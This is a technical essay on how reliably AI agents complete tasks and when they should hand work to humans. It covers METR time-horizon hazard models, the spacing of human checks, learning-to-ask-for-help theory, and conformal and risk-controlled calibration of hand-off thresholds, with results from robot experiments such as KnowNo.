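Steps are hard to count in open-ended work, so METR measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

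Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Survival analysis calls this a constant hazard, and it gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The 99% horizon follows in three steps:

1. If doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, then success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon.
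2. Setting this equal to a success rate p and solving for the length gives Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).
3. For p = 0.99, the ratio is 0.01005 / 0.6931, or about 1/69, which Ord rounds to 1/70.

Under the same formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the horizon by about ten.

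Ord drew these curves over METR's early results and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own, even though they used one adjustable number per model instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord took the fit as a hint that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

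Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in less than a year, persuaded by Hamilton (2026), which refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The curve adds a number κ for how the hazard changes as a task goes on. κ is 1 if the hazard is constant and lower if it falls. It was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* takes 0.6 as typical.

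Compared with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. A 99% target depends on the shorter tasks. The ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon changes from 1/69 to (1/69)^(1/κ), which is about 1/1,160 at κ = 0.6.

The falling hazard could arise even if agents don't become more reliable as a run goes on. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard over all tasks can decline even when each task's hazard is constant, as Ord had already noted in 2025.

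### Measured time horizons

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on its list in March 2026, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The ratio is about 1/11, well short of the third that a constant hazard predicts. The 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve one extends:

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
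| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, fitted to both measured horizons | just over 1 hour | 10 to 20 seconds |

METR does not report 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Occasional failures on easy tasks also have a large effect on the estimate. In one check, METR recalculated the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise more than tenfold, from between 10 and 20 seconds to about four minutes.

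More data of the kind now available will not settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. Ord finds that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's when each is fitted to all the data. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

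Even the 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR has few tasks that long. The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

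The test can no longer measure the newest models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In Hamilton's results, better models had a lower hazard at every length but much the same κ, which suggests that when the 50% horizon grows tenfold, the 99% horizon also grows roughly tenfold.

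### How far apart human checks can be

An operator who wants each unchecked stretch of work to be right 99% of the time can place checks no further apart than the 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, assuming a constant hazard, each stretch could contain work that would take a human ten minutes, which the agent might finish in two or three. Under the other two curves, the operator would have to check after nearly every action.

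Frequent checks alone are not enough to reach a 99% success rate on the whole task. Suppose the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the hazard is constant, and a reviewer repairs every error she notices. To reach 99%, she can miss at most one error in 69. Checking more often limits how much work she has to redo, but it doesn't lower the share of errors she misses.

METR's results also don't show how reliable an agent is on one stretch of a longer task, because METR tests self-contained tasks of different lengths. For example, a 12-hour task that an agent completes half the time could be cut into 12 one-hour pieces. With a constant hazard, the agent would get each piece right 94% of the time and all 12 right 50% of the time. If κ is 0.6 and the hazard returns to its high initial level at the start of each piece, the agent would get each piece right 86% of the time and all 12 right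 only 15% of the time. The reviewer would then have more than twice as many errors to find as with a constant hazard. If the hazard falls only because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones, cutting up the work does not cause these extra errors.

Shortening the stretches between checks may also gain little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for the models hardly changed across tasks that take a human between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true of stretches within a task, checking every three minutes instead of every 30 would barely raise the success rate of each stretch.

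Success rates in actual work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasts built on METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The OpenAI figures also support a falling hazard, since a constant one would have cut the success rate from 46% to 21% when the task length doubled. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single interval between human checks would therefore be too short for monitoring or too long for writing serving code.

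An agent could instead hand off when its own run starts to go badly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a problem of when to stop. At each step the agent updates its estimated chance of finishing correctly, and it hands off for good when that estimate drops below

review success rate − cost of a hand-off + cost of the remaining steps

with both costs expressed as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, a hand-off costs 0.10 and each remaining step costs 0.001, the threshold is 90% with 50 steps to go and 85% at the end. This simple rule ignores the chance that the next step will clear up the doubt. Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a threshold that varies with the step, provided the warning signs at different steps are independent once it is given whether the run will succeed. In Shaikh's experiment a small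 coding model handed off to a larger one, not to a person, and it used a constant threshold, so the varying one remains untested.

### Learning that counts its questions

All these calculations assume the system does not change. But each hand-off produces an answer, and a system that learns from it may not need to ask again. Some robots already store corrections and reuse them.

Li, Littman and Walsh gave this idea a strict form in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Cases arrive one at a time, in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner must either answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after saying "I don't know". With high probability, all the answers it gives must be within a set tolerance of the truth. Its performance is measured by the total number of times it says "I don't know". If that total has a fixed limit, the hand-off rate must fall towards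 zero as cases accumulate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's method also works here if the list of candidate rules is finite and the answers are reliable. The learner asks whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N candidates asks at most N − 1 questions.

The order of the cases determines how close it comes to that limit. Suppose a patient needs treatment when a measurement reaches an unknown cut-off that has 1,000 possible values. If each new patient falls in the middle of the uncertain range, ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. If patients arrive in ascending order, each just above the last, finding it can take 999 questions. On a continuous scale the questions may never end, although El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner handles the same problem easily when the cases are random.

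A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs far less help than one that may never give a wrong answer. With a million candidate rules, a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most about 20 mistakes, provided someone corrects it after every case. A learner that may never be wrong can need to ask 999,999 questions.

Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee, this one requires the true rule to be on the list. One wrong answer from the human can remove the true rule, and the remaining rules can then all agree on a wrong answer. Li, Littman and Walsh allow for chance in the outcomes, but the learner then has to ask about the same kind of case repeatedly. By a standard bound, estimating a probability to within five percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 answers. Their framework does not assume that similar inputs have similar answers, so the learner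 can generalise only from the list of rules. If every rule is possible, it must ask about every distinct input.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow small errors but count any irreparable harm as the end of the run. At each time step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes this probability. Multiplying these probabilities across all steps gives the chance of finishing the run without catastrophe, just as multiplying the success rates of the steps gave the success rate of a task.

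The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the run gets longer. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for one input on another input reduces safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

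Similarity alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, the range of inputs could have 10,000 sections, where knowing the safe action in one reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

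The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The other is a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of answers), together with inputs that do not concentrate in a tiny region. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

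1. It keeps a weighted pool of candidate policies. At random steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with him.
2. At other steps it draws a policy from the pool and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has taken that action on a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the loss from each one small. If n numbers describe each input and the run lasts T steps, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the system asks a question shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

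These rates are slow. Halving the bound on the hand-off rate takes a run 64 times as long with one number per input, and about four trillion times as long with ten. An actual system might learn faster than the bound guarantees, but an operator cannot usefully predict from the theorem when the questions will become rare.

The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's own reliability. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, and so does an agent that matches the mentor. The theory also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy, so it does not cover a clinician who changes her practice or tires during a shift.

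The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. Two patient records can be identical except for one line about dialysis. If the measure places them close together, the agent may copy an action that is safe for one patient and fatal for the other. Without any assumption about similarity, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that no algorithm can succeed in general, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

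The 2024 paper covers safety but leaves open whether an agent can also do its job well when its actions permanently change its surroundings. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), Plaut, Russell and others proved that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns high reward in such environments, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks to zero.

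## Theory: guaranteeing a success rate from a limited sample

The hand-off rates calculated so far assume that the operator knows how a system's errors are spread over its confidence scores. In practice, the operator has only a calibration set, which is a sample of labelled cases held back for choosing the threshold. A threshold that meets the target on this sample can miss it on later cases. For example, a system that fails on 1.5% of cases at some threshold has a 42% chance of failing on no more than two of 200 calibration cases, which would give an observed success rate of at least 99%.

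Three procedures turn such a sample into a guarantee. They work with any model, even a bad one, and its scores need not be accurate probabilities. But the calibration cases must be independent draws from the same population as the future cases.

### Split conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues use split conformal prediction in KnowNo, their system for robots that ask for help. The method needs a model that scores every possible answer, N calibration cases with known answers, and a tolerated failure rate ε.

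1. For each calibration case, record the score the model gave to the true answer.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position v, where v is (N + 1) × ε rounded down.
3. For each new case, keep every answer that scores at or above the threshold.
4. If exactly one answer remains, act on it. Otherwise ask the human, who picks the right answer from the list or stops the task if it isn't there.

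With 400 calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, v is 60, so the threshold is the 60th lowest score. The system excludes the true answer to a new case only if that answer scores below the threshold. Since the new case comes from the same population as the other 400, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 60 is 60/401, or just under 15%. If the human's help is accurate, the system succeeds at least 85% of the time.

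That 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator who keeps using one set may get a lower success rate. Across sets, the true success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. In this example, it falls below 85% for nearly half of all calibration sets and below about 81% for the worst 1%.

Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a stricter target than the one they promise. To promise 85% with 99% confidence from 400 cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the 44th lowest score, which corresponds to a target of about 89%, instead of the 60th. The lower threshold leaves more answers on the lists, so the robot asks more questions.

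When a task has many steps, each calibration case is a whole task. Ren and colleagues score each task by the lowest score that the right action received at any step, and set the threshold from these task scores. The robot can then apply the threshold one step at a time, because the lowest score clears it only if the right action's score at every step does.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The conformal guarantee covers all cases, including those the human finishes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure limits the error rate among only the cases the system keeps. Its inputs are a classifier, a confidence score for each answer, m labelled cases, a target error rate, and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee is wrong.

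1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and take the score of the middle case as the first threshold.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which the classifier would make so few errors with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try (the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up).
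3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among the kept cases is at most the bound. The bound can exceed the target, for instance when the score ranks cases badly, so an operator has to check the bound against the target or go back to the lowest threshold that passed.

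Suppose the classifier keeps 1,000 of 2,000 cases and gets five of them wrong, an observed error rate of 0.5%. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.05%. If the search tries 11 thresholds, the bound rises to about 1.4%, because each extra threshold is another chance to see a low error rate by luck.

The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses each one based on the last result. The guarantee still holds if the true error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. In that case, if a safe threshold fails by chance, the search only moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe.

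Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result was on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier could name five categories per photograph and was right if the true one was among them. They set the threshold on about 25,000 photographs and checked it on another 25,000. With a target error rate of 2%, the network ResNet-50 classified 59% of the second set and got 1.9% of those wrong. An older network, VGG-16, classified 54%. When ResNet-50 had to name a single category, it classified only 26% at the same target.

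Geifman and El-Yaniv state the 2% guarantee with 99.9% confidence, but their figures support a weaker claim. Of the photographs used to set the threshold, ResNet-50 kept about 14,850 and made about 269 errors on them. A network with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make that few errors about 5% of the time. The result therefore supports the 2% guarantee with roughly 95% confidence, and only if the threshold had been chosen in advance. By the paper's formula, the bound at 99.9% confidence should be about 2.3%, not the published 2.00%. Interpolating between the published results suggests that a 2% guarantee with 99.9% confidence would have allowed coverage of about 55%.

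### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The operator lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set, and sets a tolerated failure rate α and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee is wrong.

1. For each threshold, count the system's failures on the calibration cases.
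2. Calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly α. This is the p-value, and it comes from the binomial distribution.
3. Certify the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, after a correction for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Among the certified thresholds, choose the one with the fewest hand-offs. If there are none, return nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold has a true failure rate of at most α. Because this guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once, the operator can even use the same data to choose any of them.

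The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for R2-VLA, a robot control system that tests ten thresholds with a δ of 5%, so each p-value must be 0.5% or lower. In the paper's example, a robot has no failures in 50 calibration runs, and the tolerated failure rate is 10%. The p-value is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52%, so with ten thresholds the robot narrowly misses certification. With a single threshold chosen in advance, 29 runs without a failure would have been enough.

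Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the correction. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the one most likely to pass, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of δ. If the target covers all cases and the human is reliable, the operator would naturally start with a threshold that hands off nearly everything, then test thresholds that hand off progressively fewer cases.

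The order of testing thresholds needs more care if the target covers only the cases the system keeps. The strictest threshold keeps very few cases, so it can fail the test even with no errors and end the search immediately. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that kept fewer than 25 photographs. They also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them.

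Unlike the other two procedures, Learn then Test can account for the human's mistakes, because the operator decides what counts as a failure and can judge each case by its final outcome, after the human has dealt with it. Liu and colleagues do this for entire robot tasks, with a separately trained control program standing in for the human expert. The drawback is that they have to run all 200 calibration tasks again for each of the ten thresholds, since a request for help changes the rest of the task.

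### The smallest sufficient sample

The best possible calibration result is no failures at all, and this sets a minimum sample size. A system with a true failure rate of ε gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To certify a failure rate of at most ε, the operator needs this probability to be no higher than δ, so

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

For a 99% target and 99% confidence, that is ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2, or 459 cases. Rounding up in the same way gives the other entries:

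| Target success rate | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Cases needed at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Adding a nine to the target success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many cases. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number by only about half. These numbers assume one threshold and no failures. A single failure raises the requirement for 99% success at 99% confidence from 459 cases to about 660. Applying the Bonferroni correction to 1,000 candidate thresholds raises the requirement for 99% success at 95% confidence from 299 cases to 986.

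If the sample is smaller than the minimum, the system has to ask every time. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 1.8% chance of no failures in 400 cases. That is more than the 1% allowed at 99% confidence, so no threshold can pass. Learn then Test therefore returns none, and the operator has to hand off every case. Split conformal prediction has this fallback built in. Even the lowest of the 400 scores is too high to serve as the threshold, so the system keeps every answer on every list. With 400 cases, the operator can certify a success rate of at most about 98.9% at 99% confidence.

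Handing every case to a human meets the target success rate only if the human meets it. A hospital that wants statistical proof that its clinicians are right 99% of the time needs as many cases to test them as it would need to test an AI system, and it needs a way to establish the right answers without relying on those clinicians.

A sample just above the minimum still leads to many extra hand-offs. Take the worked example of a model that is 90% accurate, has an AUROC of 0.90 and passes cases to a perfect human. It reaches 99% success by handing off 36% of cases, if the operator knows its error rate at every threshold. An operator who has to prove 99% success with 95% confidence from a sample needs a stricter threshold:

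| Labelled cases | Most failures allowed | Approximate hand-off rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | 1% of cases | 36% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 52% |
| Fewer than 299 | No result is good enough | 100% |

With 1,000 cases, the operator has to aim for a failure rate of about 0.4% to be likely to pass. The model and the human are the same in every row, so all the extra hand-offs are due to the operator not knowing the true failure rate.

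Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with their robots. When they raised the number of calibration runs from 50 to 400, the share of steps on which the robot asked for help fell from 55.1% to 45.9%, while the average success rate stayed at about 72%.

Labelling a few hundred cases can take only a few hours. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and four hours to label 400 multi-step ones. At the slower pace, the 4,603 cases for a 99.9% target would take 46 hours. Clinical records would take far longer if a specialist had to read each one. Repeated runs of the same task can't replace new cases. METR's results show that an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so 459 runs spread across 50 tasks provide much less information than runs of 459 different tasks.

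### Groups and individual cases

All three guarantees concern averages. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk in Learn then Test as the expected loss on a randomly drawn case. A hospital could have a valid 95% guarantee across all its patients but a success rate of 60% for the 5% on dialysis, if the rate for the others was about 97%.

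Calibrating a separate threshold for each group requires a separate sample from each group. Guaranteeing 99% success with 99% confidence in one group takes at least 459 cases, so ten groups take at least 4,590. If the 99% confidence has to apply to all ten guarantees together, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 688 cases per group, or 6,880 in total.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, try to reduce this problem by arranging the groups in a tree. On a set of 1,172 school science questions, the top of the tree contains all the questions and the branches contain easy, medium and hard ones. Their method works as follows:

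1. Starting with the smallest groups, find the loosest threshold in each group at which an upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. The tolerated probability of a wrong guarantee is divided among the groups.
2. Calibrate each larger group only on the questions that its smaller groups did not answer. These are harder than average, so a threshold based on the whole group would be too loose.
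3. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group first and then those of the larger groups. Decline to answer if the question fails them all.

The limit was a 10% error rate among answered questions, with 95% confidence. With a single threshold, a small model called Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With the tree, it answered only 47.8% and got 1.8% of those wrong. If the declined questions went to a human, the hand-off rate would rise from 15% to 52%. The tree stayed within the limit in all 500 random splits of the data, but its 1.8% error rate was far below the 10% allowed, so many of the extra hand-offs were not needed to meet the overall limit. Dividing up the confidence accounted for about 11 points of the 37-point drop in the share of questions answered.

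The single threshold broke the limit in 11% of the splits, more than twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a small calibration set making the bound loose, but a loose bound would be too cautious and produce fewer violations. A more likely cause is that they test 100 thresholds and use the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. They also count a violation whenever the error rate in the test half exceeds 10%, which can happen by chance even if the true rate is lower.

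These methods cannot guarantee a success rate for each individual case. That would mean treating every patient as a separate group, and the hospital would need hundreds of labelled patients who resembled her in every respect that affects the model's errors. An operator can instead define groups by the differences that matter most, and hand off every case from a group that is too small to certify. Salem and colleagues apply the larger group's threshold to such cases, which lets the AI keep more of them but gives up the separate guarantee for the small group.

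### Changed conditions

A threshold can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set where half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded it in any trial.

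Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which might itself have caused the single threshold to fail, so they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from a different model. Across the three models they tested, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. Group-wise calibration therefore helps protect against a change in the mix of familiar groups, but not against cases within a group becoming harder or a new kind of case appearing.

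Changing the system can also invalidate the threshold. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating brought the rate down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, needed no new threshold. An operator can't easily tell in advance which changes are harmless, so it is safest to recalibrate after each one.

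Recalibration requires the same minimum sample size. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a harder exam to the science questions and recalibrated it on varying numbers of the new questions. With 25, it could not answer anything, because a model with a 10% error rate has a 7% chance of getting all 25 right. With 50, it answered 28% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70%, about as many as when they calibrated it on the science questions from the start. With the old threshold, it answered 29%, and reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones raised this to 38%. But reweighting depends on an estimate of how the two sets differ, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee.

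When a system learns from its hand-offs, each update invalidates its threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore store the expert's corrections in batches, and after each batch they draw new calibration tasks and rerun all the tests. They divide the 5% chance of a wrong guarantee among the planned rounds. An operator who recalibrates every month for a year and wants 95% confidence that all 12 thresholds achieve 99% success needs at least 546 new cases a month, compared with 299 for a single calibration.

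The cases that the system hands off in normal operation cannot make up this sample on their own, because they are the ones where its confidence was lowest. The operator also has to send the human a random selection of the cases the system would have handled alone. For a system that processes 10,000 cases a month, a random sample of 546 adds review work on up to 5.5% of cases.

Labelling mistakes usually make a threshold stricter. When Salem and colleagues randomly corrupted 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% corrupted it fell to 9%. The corrupted labels made right answers look wrong, so the model appeared less reliable than it was. For a 99.9% target, one right answer marked wrong in every 1,000 would use up the whole error allowance. Mistakes that the labeller and the model share have the opposite effect. They hide real failures, so the operator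 may certify a threshold that is too loose.

### Guarantees that useless systems can meet

A system can keep its conformal guarantee and still ask for help in every case. Ren and colleagues found this when they compared ways of scoring a robot's options in simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks". With the same 85% target, the robot asked for help in 79% of cases when the language model scored the options as a multiple-choice question, and in 100% when they scored each option by the likelihood of its full wording.

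If the scores are true probabilities, split conformal prediction produces the shortest lists of answers, on average, of any method with the same guarantee. This doesn't necessarily minimise the number of questions, because the system asks the user one question whether a list has two answers or five. Ren and colleagues leave the problem of minimising questions to future work.

Systems without a formal guarantee can be just as impractical. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024), Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues set a threshold meant to make at least 90% of BLIP2's answers right. BLIP2, an early model that answers questions about images, then answered fewer than 4% of the questions and declined 94% of those it would have got right.

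They tried to recover some of these answers by having the model gather more evidence. When BLIP2's confidence was too low, a language model generated simpler questions about the same image for it to answer. If BLIP2 had high confidence in enough relevant details, and these supported its original answer, the system gave that answer. This raised coverage from 3.8% to 26.0%, but the error rate rose from 6.1% to 14.3%, above the 10% limit. Two stronger models also slightly exceeded the limit with this method. The method worked better with a limit of 20%. LLaVA-1.5, one of the stronger models, went from answering 59% of the questions to 73%, with an error rate of 19.5%.

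The extra answers in this method depend on a second decision rule, which the guarantee for the original threshold does not cover. An operator could run Learn then Test on the two rules together, using new labelled cases, and keep only the settings that pass. The operator could then compare coverage at the same certified error rate to see whether the additional evidence reduces hand-offs.

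## Experiments: robots with a set success target

Conformal prediction lets a user set a target success rate and uses it to determine when a robot should ask a human for help. Ren and colleagues built KnowNo in 2023 to test this on real robot arms. Earlier language-model planners either never asked for help or asked whenever the model's output expressed uncertainty, so users had no setting for reducing mistakes.

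### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

A language model can phrase the same plan in many ways. It divides its probability among these phrasings, and it gives long sentences less probability than short ones. A low probability for one sentence therefore doesn't mean that the model is unsure what the user wants. KnowNo avoids both problems by working as follows:

1. The model reads a text description of the scene and the user's instruction, and writes four different next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
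2. The model reads all five options and chooses a letter. The probabilities it gives the five letters are the confidence scores.
3. The robot drops the options below the conformal threshold. It acts if one survives and asks the user to choose if several do. If the right choice is E, the user describes the missing action.

Conformal prediction needs independent examples, but in a task with several steps, what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score the right action receives at any step.

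If the right actions in a three-step task scored 0.62, 0.31 and 0.55, the task's score is the lowest of these, 0.31. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the right action at every step, but a threshold of 0.40 removes it at the second step.

The calibration scores come from runs in which every earlier action was correct, but the guarantee also covers runs in which the robot might go wrong. As long as the right action remains among the robot's options, either the robot takes it or the user picks it, so the run continues as in calibration. Once the right action is excluded, the task counts as failed, whatever happens in later steps.

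### How often KnowNo asked

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items on a table. Ren and colleagues simulated a user who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts and sweets, and they told the language model only some of these preferences. They set a 75% success target and ran 50 trials. The robot chose the right plan in 76% of them, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. If each of a trial's three steps independently had a 58% chance of a question, 93% of trials would include at least one, so the questions were hardly concentrated in particular trials.

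The second robot worked in an office kitchen, where it put things in drawers, a microwave or the right recycling bin. Some instructions didn't specify which drawer or bowl the user meant, and others required the robot to work out what "it" referred to. With an 85% target, the robot planned correctly in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it planned correctly in 62%.

KnowNo asked for human help less often than the simpler method Ren and colleagues compared it with, which keeps adding options until their total probability passes a set level. When they adjusted that method to plan as well as KnowNo, it asked for help in every sorting trial and in 81% of kitchen cases.

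Even so, KnowNo did not target its questions well. If the kitchen robot had ignored its confidence scores, asked about a random 67% of cases and received the right action each time, it would have planned correctly in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87% of cases, the same as KnowNo. In the sorting task, a person who took over a random 59% of the trials would have raised plan success to 76%, and would have handled about as many steps as KnowNo asked about. This comparison somewhat favors random asking, because KnowNo's users could choose only among the options it had kept. But it shows that a system can meet its target even if its scores do little to identify the cases that need help.

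#### A weaker model and the same guarantee

Ren and colleagues ran most of their experiments with PaLM 2-L, a language model from Google. When they replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a test of the kitchen task that didn't move the actual robot, plan success stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B regardless of their content, so right answers often had low scores. KnowNo sets its threshold by the lowest-scoring right answers in the calibration set, so a worse model gets a lower threshold. More wrong options then pass the threshold along with the right one, and the robot has to ask the user to choose. With GPT-3.5, the user therefore had to answer 19 more questions per 100 tasks than with the stronger model to reach the same success rate.

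Both models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than the models of 2026, so these help rates don't predict how often a current robot would ask for help. With the same mechanism, a robot using a better model should ask less often at the same success target. But any robot will still have to ask if the instruction leaves out something that only the user knows.

### Needless questions and confident mistakes

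A lower help rate is not always an improvement, since a robot told to fetch "that soda" should ask if there are two sodas on the counter. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore count two kinds of error separately:

- The over-ask rate is the share of clear tasks on which the robot asks anyway.
- The overstep rate is the share of mistakes among the cases where the robot is certain enough to act alone. It equals one minus selective accuracy.

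They also tried to reduce both errors by having the model reason about the ambiguity before it scores the options. They first gave a model 400 tasks with the valid actions for each, and had it explain why those actions were valid. When the robot receives a new instruction, it retrieves the three most similar examples and uses them to guide its reasoning about the new case. It then applies a conformal threshold, as KnowNo does.

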